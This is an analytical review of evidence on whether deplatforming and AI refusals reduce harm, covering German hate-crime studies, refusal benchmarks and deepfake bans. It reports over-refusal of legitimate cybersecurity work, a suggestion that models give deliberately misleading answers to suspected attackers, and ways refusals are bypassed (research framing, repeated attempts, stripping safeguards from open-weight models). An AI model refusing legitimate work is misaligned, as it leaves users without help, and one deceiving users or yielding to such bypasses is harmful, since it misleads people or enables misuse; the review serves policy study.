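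Adding years of data helps, but slowly. With *k* years on each side of the ban, the expected difference is 2*k* and its standard deviation is 4.2√*k*. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires an expected difference of about 2.8 standard deviations, which takes about 35 years on each side. The same calculation gives the smallest fall that a shorter study could reliably detect.

| Years of data on each side of the ban | Smallest fall with an 80% chance of detection |
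|---|---|
| 1 | About 90% |
| 5 | About 50% |
| 10 | About 36% |
| 35 | About 20% |

These figures are optimistic, because real attacks inspire imitators and so cluster, which adds to chance variation. Combining data from 20 such countries would cut the 35 years to less than two. But a large platform usually bans a group everywhere at once, which leaves no unaffected countries for comparison.

Terrorism is rare, so a study that finds no change in it after a ban is weak evidence that the ban had no effect. The problem is even worse for AI-enabled catastrophes, which are rarer still. To detect an effect, researchers have to study more common kinds of violence, and the best data are on hate crimes against refugees in Germany.

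### When Facebook and the internet went down

More than a million refugees entered Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them rose sharply. The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) had more Facebook followers than any other German party, and it let users post directly on its page. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. In weeks when people posted more about refugees on the AfD's page, incidents rose most in the places where the most people used that page.

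That pattern doesn't show that the posts caused the attacks, because the same events could have angered people both online and offline. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at technical failures, whose timing should have nothing to do with refugees. They found 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week, and eight major nationwide Facebook outages.

Relative to the number of refugees, attacks were about 70% lower during the local internet outages and about 40% lower in weeks with a Facebook outage. During both kinds of outage, the link between posts about refugees and attacks in places with many AfD users disappeared. These figures come from the 2019 draft. The journal version, *Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), also uses both kinds of outage and concludes that social media "can act as a propagation mechanism for violent crimes".

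The 70% figure probably depends on a handful of attacks. The data contain 3,335 incidents in about 496,000 municipality-weeks, or 0.007 per municipality per week. At that rate, 313 municipality-weeks would contain about two incidents even with the internet working. The places with outages may not have been typical, but their expected number of incidents was probably still small. The researchers also assigned 313 imaginary outages at random, 500 times. In 97% of these trials, the imaginary outages gave weaker evidence than the real ones that outages weaken the link between posts and attacks. This somewhat supports the finding about the link, but it doesn't test the 70% figure.

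The Facebook outages involve far more attacks, because Germany averaged about 30 incidents a week. But there were only eight outages, and attacks varied a lot from week to week during the refugee crisis, so the outages may simply have happened in quiet weeks. Facebook outages also tend to last hours, so a 40% fall over a whole week looks too large. Comparing places with many and few AfD users in the same week avoids the problem of quiet weeks. That comparison also suggests that the outages reduced attacks, though the statistical evidence is weaker.

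Unlike a ban on an extremist group, a Facebook outage cuts off everyone, including the people who argue against extremists, and it ends before anyone has time to rebuild a community elsewhere. The outages are therefore evidence about whether access to Facebook helps turn anger into violence, but they can't show what happens once a banned group has settled on Telegram.

### Germany's law on hateful posts

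Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) became law in October 2017, and its fines of up to €50 million applied from January 2018. It covered social media platforms with more than two million registered users in Germany. Users could report a post as illegal, and the platform then had 24 hours to remove it if it was clearly illegal and up to seven days in harder cases (Andres and Slivko, 2021, *Combating Online Hate Speech*). Platforms didn't have to search for illegal posts themselves. The government could fine a company for running its complaints system badly, but not for getting individual decisions wrong. By September 2021 only one fine had taken legal effect, against Facebook for a faulty compliance report.

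Platforms sometimes blocked the accounts behind reported posts, but NetzDG didn't require them to close any community, and the AfD kept its Facebook page. The law's effects are therefore only indirect evidence about deplatforming.

The law's measured effects online were modest. Andres and Slivko compared followers of right-wing parties in Germany with similar users elsewhere, mainly in Austria, and found that the law reduced the number of hateful tweets about migration and related topics by about 10%, or roughly one fewer insulting tweet per user every two months. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) found that the toxicity of AfD followers' tweets about refugees fell by about 5%.

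They also report a 19% fall among the users whose earlier tweets were the most toxic. As with the Reddit users picked for being active, some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. The 5% figure is more reliable because the researchers picked those users for following the AfD, not for past toxicity.

### Whether attacks on refugees fell

To study violence, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents from 2016 to 2019. Most were property damage at refugee homes, and 1,693 were assaults. The researchers couldn't observe who had seen hateful posts, so they used the number of AfD Facebook followers per resident in each municipality as a measure of exposure. If removing posts reduced violence, incidents should have fallen most where exposure had been highest. Their model is a form of difference-in-differences:

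arcsinh(*yᵢₜ*) = θ(*AfDᵢ* × *Postₜ*) + controls + γ*ᵢ* + δ*ₜ* + ε*ᵢₜ*

- *yᵢₜ* is the number of incidents in municipality *i* in quarter *t*. The function arcsinh behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works for zero.
- *AfDᵢ* is the municipality's exposure, measured in standard deviations.
- *Postₜ* is 0 before October 2017 and 1 from then on.
- γ*ᵢ* allows for lasting differences between municipalities, and δ*ₜ* for changes that affected all of Germany at once.
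- ε*ᵢₜ* is the unexplained variation, as in the Parler model.

In the researchers' preferred version, θ is −0.009, which they interpret as a 1% fall in incidents for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The effect appeared in the quarter when NetzDG became law and lasted for the next two years.

### Why the fall may not be 1%

A change in a logarithm is roughly a percentage change, but that isn't true of arcsinh when many values are zero. Going from 10 incidents to 11 raises arcsinh by about 0.095, close to the true 10% increase. Going from 0 to 1 raises it by 0.88, even though no percentage can describe an increase from zero. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, show that when a policy changes how many values are zero, a researcher can get an effect of any size from such a function just by changing the units. They conclude that nobody should read these results as percentages.

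This matters a lot because about half of the municipalities had no incidents in any of the four years. Jiménez Durán and colleagues also ran their model on the plain number of incidents. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with 0.022 fewer incidents per quarter, a fall of about 12% from the pre-law average of 0.19.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues consider a 1% fall in violence plausible because the toxicity of AfD followers' tweets fell by 5%. The larger figure, a 12% fall for each standard deviation of exposure, is harder to explain by such a modest change online.

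### Whether the law caused the fall

Incidents were falling across Germany anyway. The totals in the paper work out to an average of about 0.10 incidents per municipality per quarter after the law, roughly half the earlier figure. This decline could produce a false effect because incidents were more common where exposure was higher. Over the whole period, the most exposed 25% of municipalities averaged 0.33 incidents per quarter, and the least exposed 25% averaged 0.04. If incidents halve everywhere for reasons unrelated to the law, the first group loses about 0.17 incidents and the second only 0.02. In a model based on the number of incidents, that difference would look like an effect of the law. Using arcsinh creates a similar problem because it leaves small numbers almost unchanged.

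The researchers control for population, but that only partly solves the problem. Municipalities in the second-highest quarter for exposure had about as many people as those in the highest, but only about a third as many incidents.

Two findings suggest that a general decline in incidents doesn't explain the result. First, incidents had peaked in early 2016, well before the law, but places with high and low exposure followed similar trends until it took effect. If a general decline were producing a false effect, those trends should have diverged earlier. Second, after the researchers accounted for Facebook followers, incidents in places where more people voted for the AfD rose relative to elsewhere. This makes it less likely that the result reflects right-wing areas calming down after the refugee crisis or the September 2017 election.

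Chen and Roth recommend Poisson regression for estimating a percentage change in data with many zeros. It would also help here because it compares proportional changes, so an equal percentage fall everywhere would not look like an effect of the law. Jiménez Durán and colleagues don't report a Poisson regression. Their result is reasonable evidence that incidents fell more in exposed places, but weaker evidence that the law caused this.

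### Group attacks and attitudes

A law against hateful posts could reduce violence by making it harder to organise attacks or by making people less hostile to refugees. Jiménez Durán and colleagues think the law they studied made attacks harder to organise, because its estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person.

The evidence that the law disrupted coordination is thin. Only 9% of the incident descriptions gave the number of attackers. Group attacks were also more common than lone attacks among those incidents, and the estimates mostly reflect changes in the number of attacks rather than percentage changes. If there were twice as many group attacks and both kinds fell by the same percentage, the estimated effect on group attacks would be twice as large even if the law had not disrupted coordination.

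The evidence on attitudes is better. A large German household survey asked the same people about refugees in 2016 and 2018. People who used social media at least weekly did not become more favourable to refugees than people who used it less often or not at all. Among all respondents, the only statistically significant difference was in the opposite direction. AfD supporters who used social media didn't become more favourable either, though the survey included far fewer of them. So if the law did reduce violence, it probably didn't do so by changing people's minds about refugees.

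### Where the figure of 250 comes from

The comparison between municipalities measures only how much more incidents fell in exposed places than elsewhere, so it can't show how many crimes the law prevented nationally. To estimate a national figure, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used synthetic control. They built a synthetic Germany by weighting 21 other countries to match Germany's hate crime record from 2009 to 2016. This analysis covers hate crimes against all groups, and the German figures include only violent ones.

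From 2018 to 2020, Germany averaged 0.0301 fewer hate crimes per 10,000 people each year than its synthetic version. In a country of about 83 million people, that is about 250 fewer crimes a year. The 2016 rate was 0.18 per 10,000, or roughly 1,500 crimes, so the difference is about a sixth of that year's total.

Lithuania makes up 55% of the synthetic Germany. Germany's hate crime rate more than doubled between 2013 and 2016, when many refugees arrived, and it might have dropped as the crisis passed even without the law. Lithuania took in few refugees, so its rate had no such reason to drop. A good match before the law is therefore weak evidence that the two countries' rates would have kept matching without it.

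The researchers tried several other versions. The table converts their estimates into crimes per year, using the same population.

| Version | Change per 10,000 people | Crimes a year | One-sided *p* | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.030 | −250 | 0.045 | 0.227 |
| Without Lithuania | −0.036 | −300 | 0.048 | 0.143 |
| Without the country whose removal weakens the result most | −0.014 | −120 | 0.190 | 0.524 |
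| Data ending in 2019 | −0.051 | −420 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Data ending in 2021 | −0.086 | −710 | 0.056 | 0.111 |

So the result doesn't depend on Lithuania alone, but its size varies about sixfold. The version that ends in 2019 has the strongest statistical support and avoids the first year of the pandemic.

The *p*-values come from repeating the analysis as if each of the other countries had passed the law instead. In the main version, the one-sided test gives 1/22 ≈ 0.045, because Germany's fall stood out more than any other country's. The two-sided test also counts rises, and it gives 5/22 ≈ 0.227, because four other countries had changes at least as unusual as Germany's. The one-sided test makes sense only if the law could not have increased violence, but a backlash was a real possibility.

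Jiménez Durán and colleagues also ran the same analysis on homicides, which the law should not have affected. They found no clear change, so a general fall in violent crime is unlikely to explain the result.

In a later article, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) describe NetzDG as having "instant online and offline effects". That is too confident. The municipal and national estimates use different data and both suggest a fall, which is some evidence that the law worked, but something other than the law could plausibly explain each result.

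### Removing posts and removing communities

Even if NetzDG prevented hate crimes, banning extremist communities might not. The law relied on users to report posts, and Andres and Slivko note that people are unlikely to report a hateful post when only like-minded users see it. NetzDG therefore probably worked mainly on posts that other people saw and objected to, and had the least effect inside closed extremist groups, which are the ones that platforms ban.

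A ban could reduce violence more than NetzDG did, because it takes away the place where members meet and plan. But it could also reduce violence less, or increase it, if the most committed members regroup somewhere harder to watch. NetzDG gave people little reason to move, since they could stay on Facebook and lose only the occasional post. Visits to the large platforms it covered rose by about 9% relative to the comparison sites and countries. Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared those platforms only with Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, so we can't tell from their data whether a small number of extremists left for fringe platforms.

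## What a refusal does to someone seeking harmful help from an AI system

After an AI model refuses a request, the person can give up, ask again, try another model, or carry on without AI. The refusal prevents misuse only if they give up or end up with something less useful. No published study seems to have tracked which of these people with harmful aims do. Providers can see what someone types next in the same chat, but not what they do after leaving. The available evidence comes from search engines, biology experiments and ordinary chatbot users.

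### Giving up

The best evidence on whether people give up when blocked comes from searches for images of child sexual abuse. In 2013, Google and Microsoft removed such material from their search results and began warning people who looked for it. Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, found that these searches fell by 67% in about a year, while searches for adult pornography held steady. The Russian search engine Yandex took no similar steps and had no matching rise in searches, so people don't seem to have just switched search engines.

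The drop began in July 2013, when the British prime minister's call for action made international news, but the companies didn't announce their filters and warnings until that November. Some people may therefore have stopped because they feared arrest, rather than because of the filters or warnings. Steel also couldn't rule out a move to file-sharing networks or the dark web. Some of the most determined people may already have been using Yandex, where Americans searched for such material 33 times as often as their overall use of the site would predict.

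According to WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*, Pornhub's British site issued 4.4 million warnings during a trial lasting several years, and searches for child sexual abuse material fell significantly over that time. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* that 82% of people who saw a warning did not search for such material again in the same session. That figure doesn't show how many would have searched only once anyway, or how many went to another site afterwards.

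Umbach and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, also studied a change to Google's own warning. In nine countries, Google replaced a message about reporting abuse images with one about the consequences of looking for them and where to get help. Repeat searches within a session fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to countries that had no warning. This measures the effect of the new wording, not of having a warning at all. The study also shows that people who search once out of curiosity can look like people who gave up. When police arrested a former Danish politician, the news probably led many people in Denmark to search once and then stop.

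These results probably overstate how well AI refusals deter people. The warnings told people they were looking for something illegal, whereas a chatbot's refusal usually carries no threat of arrest. Someone planning an attack also has more reason to persist than someone who typed a search on impulse.

### Asking again

Rewording a request is easy, and some ordinary users do it without much thought. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes an undergraduate who asked ChatGPT to answer a job interview question about why "you" are qualified. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got an outline, followed by a sample answer. Other students didn't reword after a refusal. None of these requests were dangerous, so the examples show only that both reactions happen.

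*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to misuse. Biology novices tried to answer hard questions relevant to biological weapons risks, and some of them could use several leading models from 2025. Of those with AI, 89.6% gave no indication of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. The abstract says that most participants "reported little difficulty", which is a stronger claim, because the 89.6% includes people who never mentioned safeguards. Some of the questions may not have triggered refusals.

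Newer models may be harder to wear down. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 60 models in nine scenes where a user pressured them, and newer models held their position more often than older ones. However, not all scenes called for a refusal, and the users weren't skilled attackers. Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers succeeded about half the time within ten attempts. That finding is more relevant to determined misuse, though it dates from 2025.

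### Using another model, or no AI

Nobody has measured how often a refusal makes someone with a harmful aim switch to another model. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could switch with almost no effort because they had several models in one tool, but they had no plan to carry out. The closest direct evidence comes from bans on AI-made sexual images.

It is easier to show that substitutes exist. *The Safety Divide*, a report by the ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models on ten prompts about hateful or dangerous subjects. OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o refused 82% of the time. One open-weight model refused nearly everything, but none of the others refused more than 63% of the time. Some of the answers were useless, though, because the models often gave wrong addresses when researchers asked for synagogues and nearby gun shops.

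The last option is to use no AI. How much someone loses by doing so depends on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which covered only work done on a computer, novices with ordinary internet access answered about 5% of questions correctly, compared with over 17% for those with AI. (The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.)

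Laboratory work gave a different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models had their safety classifiers turned off, so the difference between the groups is roughly what people would lose if every model refused to help them.

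So few people finished that the results are compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI tended to get further through the steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also cites tests by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, which found that older models gave no significant advantage over using the internet. All these studies used models that are now out of date, so a refusal by today's best models may deprive someone of much more help than these results suggest.

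### How much misuse a refusal prevents

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for harmful help, and 10% of those who get it would succeed. Without refusals, 100 people would succeed. The model refuses 600 people, who never get the help from it however they ask. Of these 600, 70% switch to a substitute that gives them a 5% chance of success, and the rest give up.

- The 400 people whom the model helps have 40 successes.
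- The 420 who switch have 21.
- The 180 who give up have none.

That makes 61 successes, so a 60% refusal rate cuts successes by 39%. In the notation used for takedowns, *A* is −60 and *B* is +21, so the displaced share is 21/60, or 35%.

More generally, let *r* be the share of people whom the model lastingly refuses and *s* the share of those who switch. If the chance of success is *p* with the first model and *q* with the substitute, then:

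cut in successes = *r* × (1 − *s* × *q*/*p*)

| Refused people who switch | Success with the substitute | Total successes | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 61 | 39% |
| 100% | 5% | 70 | 30% |
| 70% | 10% | 82 | 18% |
| 100% | 10% | 100 | 0% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a refusal rate doesn't measure the share of misuse prevented. An equally good substitute halves the benefit of refusals, even if 30% of people still give up. If everyone switches to a substitute that is half as good, refusals still prevent 30 successful attempts.

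Among other simplifications, the model treats everyone as equally capable and persistent, which probably makes refusals look more effective than they are. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 people are committed and skilled, with a 55% chance of success, while the other 900 have a 5% chance. Without refusals, 100 people would still succeed. The AI system lastingly refuses 65% of the casual group but only 15% of the committed group, so the overall rate is still 60%. As before, 420 people switch, including every committed person who is refused, and switching to the substitute halves their chances. Refusals then reduce the number of successes from 100 to about 77, a cut of only 23%.

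People who don't switch to another model may carry on without AI. If 3% of the 180 people who gave up in the first example instead succeeded without AI, the reduction would shrink from 39% to about 34%.

Other omissions make refusals look worse than they are. Some people may never ask because they expect a refusal, and repeated requests may lead the provider to ban or report an account. The model also counts every success equally, although one mass-casualty attack would matter more than many small frauds. It leaves out time too, so a success delayed by a year counts the same as an immediate one.

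### What refusal tests measure

Refusal tests measure only one of the formula's four quantities, *r*, and only roughly. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes a London non-profit's pilot of a benchmark for terrorist misuse, which covered 27 models and nearly 2,500 responses. The models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of responses opened with a refusal but then gave the content, so a program that checked only the start of each response would have counted 72% as refusals.

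Although 43% of responses weren't full refusals, Tech Against Terrorism judged that only about a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The organisation warns that a refusal rate isn't a safety rating, and that the severity of the help matters more.

The average also depends on what the testers ask and how they ask it. Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons. When the testers presented the same request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, so the 17% figure is a poor measure of what a dishonest user could get.

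The refusal rate also depends on which models are tested. People can remove refusals from open-weight models, and two altered models in the pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Assuming every model received the same number of prompts, leaving those two out would raise the full refusal rate from 57% to about 61%. Neither figure describes what typical users encounter, because a few popular models handle far more requests than the rest.

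The pilot also gave each model only one chance to answer. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of being refused, only 6% of people would still have no answer after five attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse similar ones. But the share of people a model keeps refusing must be lower than the share it refuses at first, and a test with one attempt can't measure the difference. The pilot was also only in English and covered 26 of 151 planned kinds of misuse.

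A high refusal rate can make a poor model look good. In ADL's tests, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99 out of 1 for safety, partly because it refused almost everything. GPT-5 scored 0.75, below the older GPT-4o's 0.94. ADL suggests this may be because OpenAI moved from outright refusals to safe partial answers. ADL's method would make such answers look unsafe, because it searched responses for words such as "weapon" and "racist", which also appear in answers that criticise hatred. Human reviewers checked for missing context, but ADL acknowledges they may have misclassified some responses.

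### Where the comparison with deplatforming holds

The effects of both deplatforming and AI refusals depend on what substitutes are available. Parler's users could move to other fringe platforms, and someone refused by a closed model can turn to an open-weight one. The closest comparison to AI refusals is probably the market for DDoS attacks, where customers also wanted a result and could easily switch suppliers.

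Casual and committed users of AI systems probably differ in a similar way. Bans on famous people may mainly put off casual audiences, and an AI refusal may likewise be enough to stop someone who asks on impulse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical paper on whether developers should release open-weight models, argues that even removable safeguards can be worthwhile because opportunistic users may not bother to remove them, although skilled users will. The paper doesn't measure how many people are in each group.

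Deplatforming and refusals can also make it harder for the authorities to see what people are doing. When extremists move from Twitter to private channels, outsiders see less of them. Similarly, a provider can't see what someone it has refused does with an open-weight model at home. A refusal could therefore drive away the users a provider most needs to monitor, although helping them just to keep monitoring them would be an obvious risk.

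### Where the comparison fails

Much of the benefit of deplatforming came from separating extremists from casual followers and making it harder for groups to rebuild their connections. When an AI model refuses to give someone harmful instructions, that person needs no followers and doesn't have to persuade anyone else to move. Switching to another model is therefore easier than moving to Voat was for r/fatpeoplehate's users, who found the site nearly empty. The deplatforming studies may underestimate how readily people would switch between AI models.

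A refusal doesn't push people into a more extreme community. Losing access to a chatbot could make someone angry, but they have no fellow users to reinforce that anger. The evidence that communities became more toxic after a ban therefore has little bearing on refusals.

The other big difference is what the substitute can do. A hateful post is just as hateful on Gab as on Twitter, even if fewer people read it. But a weaker AI model may give a wrong answer to a hard technical question, and someone without expertise may not notice. Refusals by the best closed models can therefore reduce successful misuse even if everyone who is refused switches to a weaker one. They help most with tasks that only the strongest models can do. For a simple task, such as writing a threatening message, an old open-weight model may work just as well, and refusals would prevent very little.

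### Why the benefit may be a delay

The capability gap for any particular task is temporary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the lag between open-weight and closed models has shortened over time. If a closed model can help with a dangerous task today and an open-weight model can do so in eight months, someone who is refused today can get help by waiting. In the first example above, the reduction in successes would shrink from 39% to 18% once the substitute caught up. By then, the best closed models would probably have new abilities, and refusals would limit misuse of those.

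A delay can still prevent harm permanently. The person may lose interest, get help or come to the attention of the police. Other people can use the time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that a new model can find.

Whether they have enough time depends on how fast they work compared with how fast attackers find a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives an example in which defenders deploy protection at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year. If both happen at random at constant rates, the average waits are two years and three months respectively. The chance that the defenders finish first, and within one year, is:

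0.5/(0.5 + 4) × (1 − *e*^−(0.5 + 4)) ≈ 0.11

If finding a substitute took a year on average instead of three months, the chance would rise to about 26%. An eight-month delay may therefore be valuable if defenders can install a fix in weeks, but nearly worthless if they need several years to replace old equipment.

### What refusals cost legitimate users

A model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones that sound similar. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them).

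Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. Defenders who said they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't, at 21.8% compared with 11.6%. This may be because people trying to trick a model often make the same claim, or because defenders mentioned permission mainly when a task was sensitive. Campbell and colleagues tested this by removing the claims of permission from refused prompts and trying them again. The rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests the claims themselves caused many of the refusals. But if the researchers retried only refused prompts, as their description implies, some of the fall could be due to chance, because some of those prompts might have been answered on a second try anyway, while prompts already answered had no chance to be refused.

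The three models in the study date from 2024, and newer training methods that judge the answer instead of the request may have reduced the problem. But because legitimate users greatly outnumber malicious ones, a model can still refuse far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cybersecurity requests are malicious, and a model refuses 60% of those and 12.2% of the rest. It would refuse 60 malicious requests and about 12,200 legitimate ones, or roughly 200 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

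Most of those refusals would delay someone by only a minute or two, while a single successful attack might cost millions, so the ratio alone doesn't show that refusals are a mistake. But defenders can't always work around a refusal. Campbell and colleagues point out that many organisations will allow only models with safety training, while attackers can use whatever they like. An automated agent that gets a refusal while responding to an attack may also be unable to reword its request, which could leave the system exposed.

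*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised users' satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. For dangerous requests, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a plausible but misleading answer instead. After a refusal, a determined person knows to look elsewhere, whereas a false answer could waste their time. But it could also waste the time of any researcher or defender whom the model mistook for an attacker, and they would have no reason to look for a better source, as they would after a refusal.

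## Evidence from bans on AI-made sexual images

The closest thing to a real test of AI refusals is the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent. Much of this misuse happens in public, so researchers can count the requests people make on forums and the images they post. They can't count private requests to a chatbot for help with weapons. Lawmakers and companies also imposed restrictions on known dates in 2025 and 2026, so researchers can compare activity before and after.

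The three best-documented cases each took something different away from users.

| Action | Case | What users lost | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a sharing site | MrDeepfakes, May 2025 | A place to post and trade images | Other forums |
| Removing models | Civitai, May 2025 | Files for making images of particular people | Copies on other sites, or tools that need only a photo |
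| Restricting a generator | Grok on X, January 2026 | A tool that made images on request | Grok's own app, or other AI tools |

The Grok case is the closest to a refusal, because the tool stopped doing what people asked. The closure of MrDeepfakes was a takedown that left people's image-making tools intact. Civitai's ban is mainly evidence about open-weight models, which people can turn to when a closed model refuses.

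### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was one of the largest websites for pornographic deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. It launched a week after Reddit banned the forum r/deepfakes in 2018. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

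On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. President Trump had already indicated he would sign it, and it became law on 19 May. MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May, a week after the House vote. Its operators said that a "critical service provider" had permanently stopped serving them.

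Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three sites that stayed open: two pornographic forums that they chose not to name, and the message board 4chan, where people use the "Adult Requests" section to ask strangers for sexual images. The study covers November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote. For each section with deepfakes, the researchers built a synthetic control from the same site's other pornographic sections.

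They tested for significance by repeating the analysis on each comparison section, much as Jiménez Durán and colleagues did with countries. For each section, they divided the average squared gap between the real and synthetic figures after the vote by the same average before it, then ranked the sections by this ratio.

| Section | Weekly measure | Average gap | *p* | Lowest possible *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
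| First forum, "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" | Posts | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| First forum, "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Second forum, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Second forum, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Second forum, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Second forum, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
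| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The 4chan result could not have met the usual 5% threshold, because only nine other sections were similar enough to compare, making 1/10 the lowest possible *p*-value. The researchers mark the result as significant anyway, which is too generous. A hack had also taken 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, so posting was still recovering when the House voted.

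On the second forum, use of the "AI-generated" tag rose significantly, but use of the "Fakes" and "Celebrities" tags did not. This difference matters because people use "Fakes" for images altered to look like someone else, and "Celebrities" also refers to real people. The "AI-generated" tag covers anything made with AI tools, so some of those posts may show people who don't exist. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also warn that users may have changed how they tagged their posts, for example by avoiding "Fakes" as the law approached.

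### Whether the activity came from MrDeepfakes

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between platforms, as they say happened with sex advertising after two large US sites closed in 2018. Their figures are good evidence that activity on the sites they studied did not fall much overall, but much weaker evidence that people moved to those sites from MrDeepfakes.

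The researchers didn't subtract the activity lost on MrDeepfakes itself. They report that the site had 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors over about seven years, or roughly 130 posts a week. Using that average, *A* is −130. The two forums' gaps add up to 840 posts a week, so the displaced share would be more than 600%. Even if all of MrDeepfakes' posting had moved to these forums, it would account for only about a sixth of the increase.

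The number of contributors is just as hard to explain by displacement. An extra 111 a week for 23 weeks comes to about 2,560 on the first forum alone, more than had ever posted on MrDeepfakes. These comparisons are rough, because MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average just before it closed, and one of its videos may have taken more work than several forum posts. Some of its viewers may also have started posting elsewhere. The "newly active" count can include the same person twice, because it covers anyone who posts after a two-month gap. But the errors would have to be very large for displacement to be the main explanation.

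The timing doesn't fit well either, because activity on the first forum began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote and seven before MrDeepfakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users were anticipating the American law or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to assess their risks by 16 March. When they moved the start date to 16 March, the average gap was 763 posts a week and the ratio used in the test rose from 79 to 635. This confirms that activity changed early, but it doesn't show that either law caused the change.

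The study also can't separate the effects of the vote and the closure, because they were only a week apart. The law might have discouraged some people while the closure sent others to new sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that any of the three sites was removing these images, so the study tests the effect of expected enforcement more than that of actual enforcement.

Better AI tools could have produced much of the increase without any ban. The comparison sections don't control for this because they mostly contain ordinary pornography, which better AI wouldn't have increased. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that video generators were reaching a threshold of realism and ease of use in 2025 that image generators had reached in 2022. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) later studied the same 4chan section for 41 days and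 identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos. About a third were videos, and two-thirds of those came from Wan, a family of open-weight models. Better tools would also explain why "AI-generated" posts rose on the second forum while "Fakes" stayed flat.

The 4chan requests are especially unlikely to have come from MrDeepfakes, which allowed only images of celebrities. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that 86% of 1,000 sampled opening posts in the 4chan section asked for faked sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends and classmates. The first forum is a more plausible destination because it also allows only images of well-known people.

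### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is the most popular site for sharing image models adapted to make pornography. Many of the files on it are LoRAs, small add-ons that teach a general open-weight model to reproduce a particular style, character or face. Training one to imitate a person takes as few as 20 photographs.

Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025 and banned models of real people in May. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind these images, cites an article by the news site 404 Media whose headline called the ban a "major blow" to AI pornography made without consent. 404 Media later reported that users had re-uploaded about 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models.

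To calculate what share of the removed models moved elsewhere, we would need to know how many Civitai removed. For a rough sense of scale, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) cites research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models of real people, most of them on model-sharing sites. The 5,000 would be about a seventh of that total. Copies may also attract far fewer downloads than the originals did.

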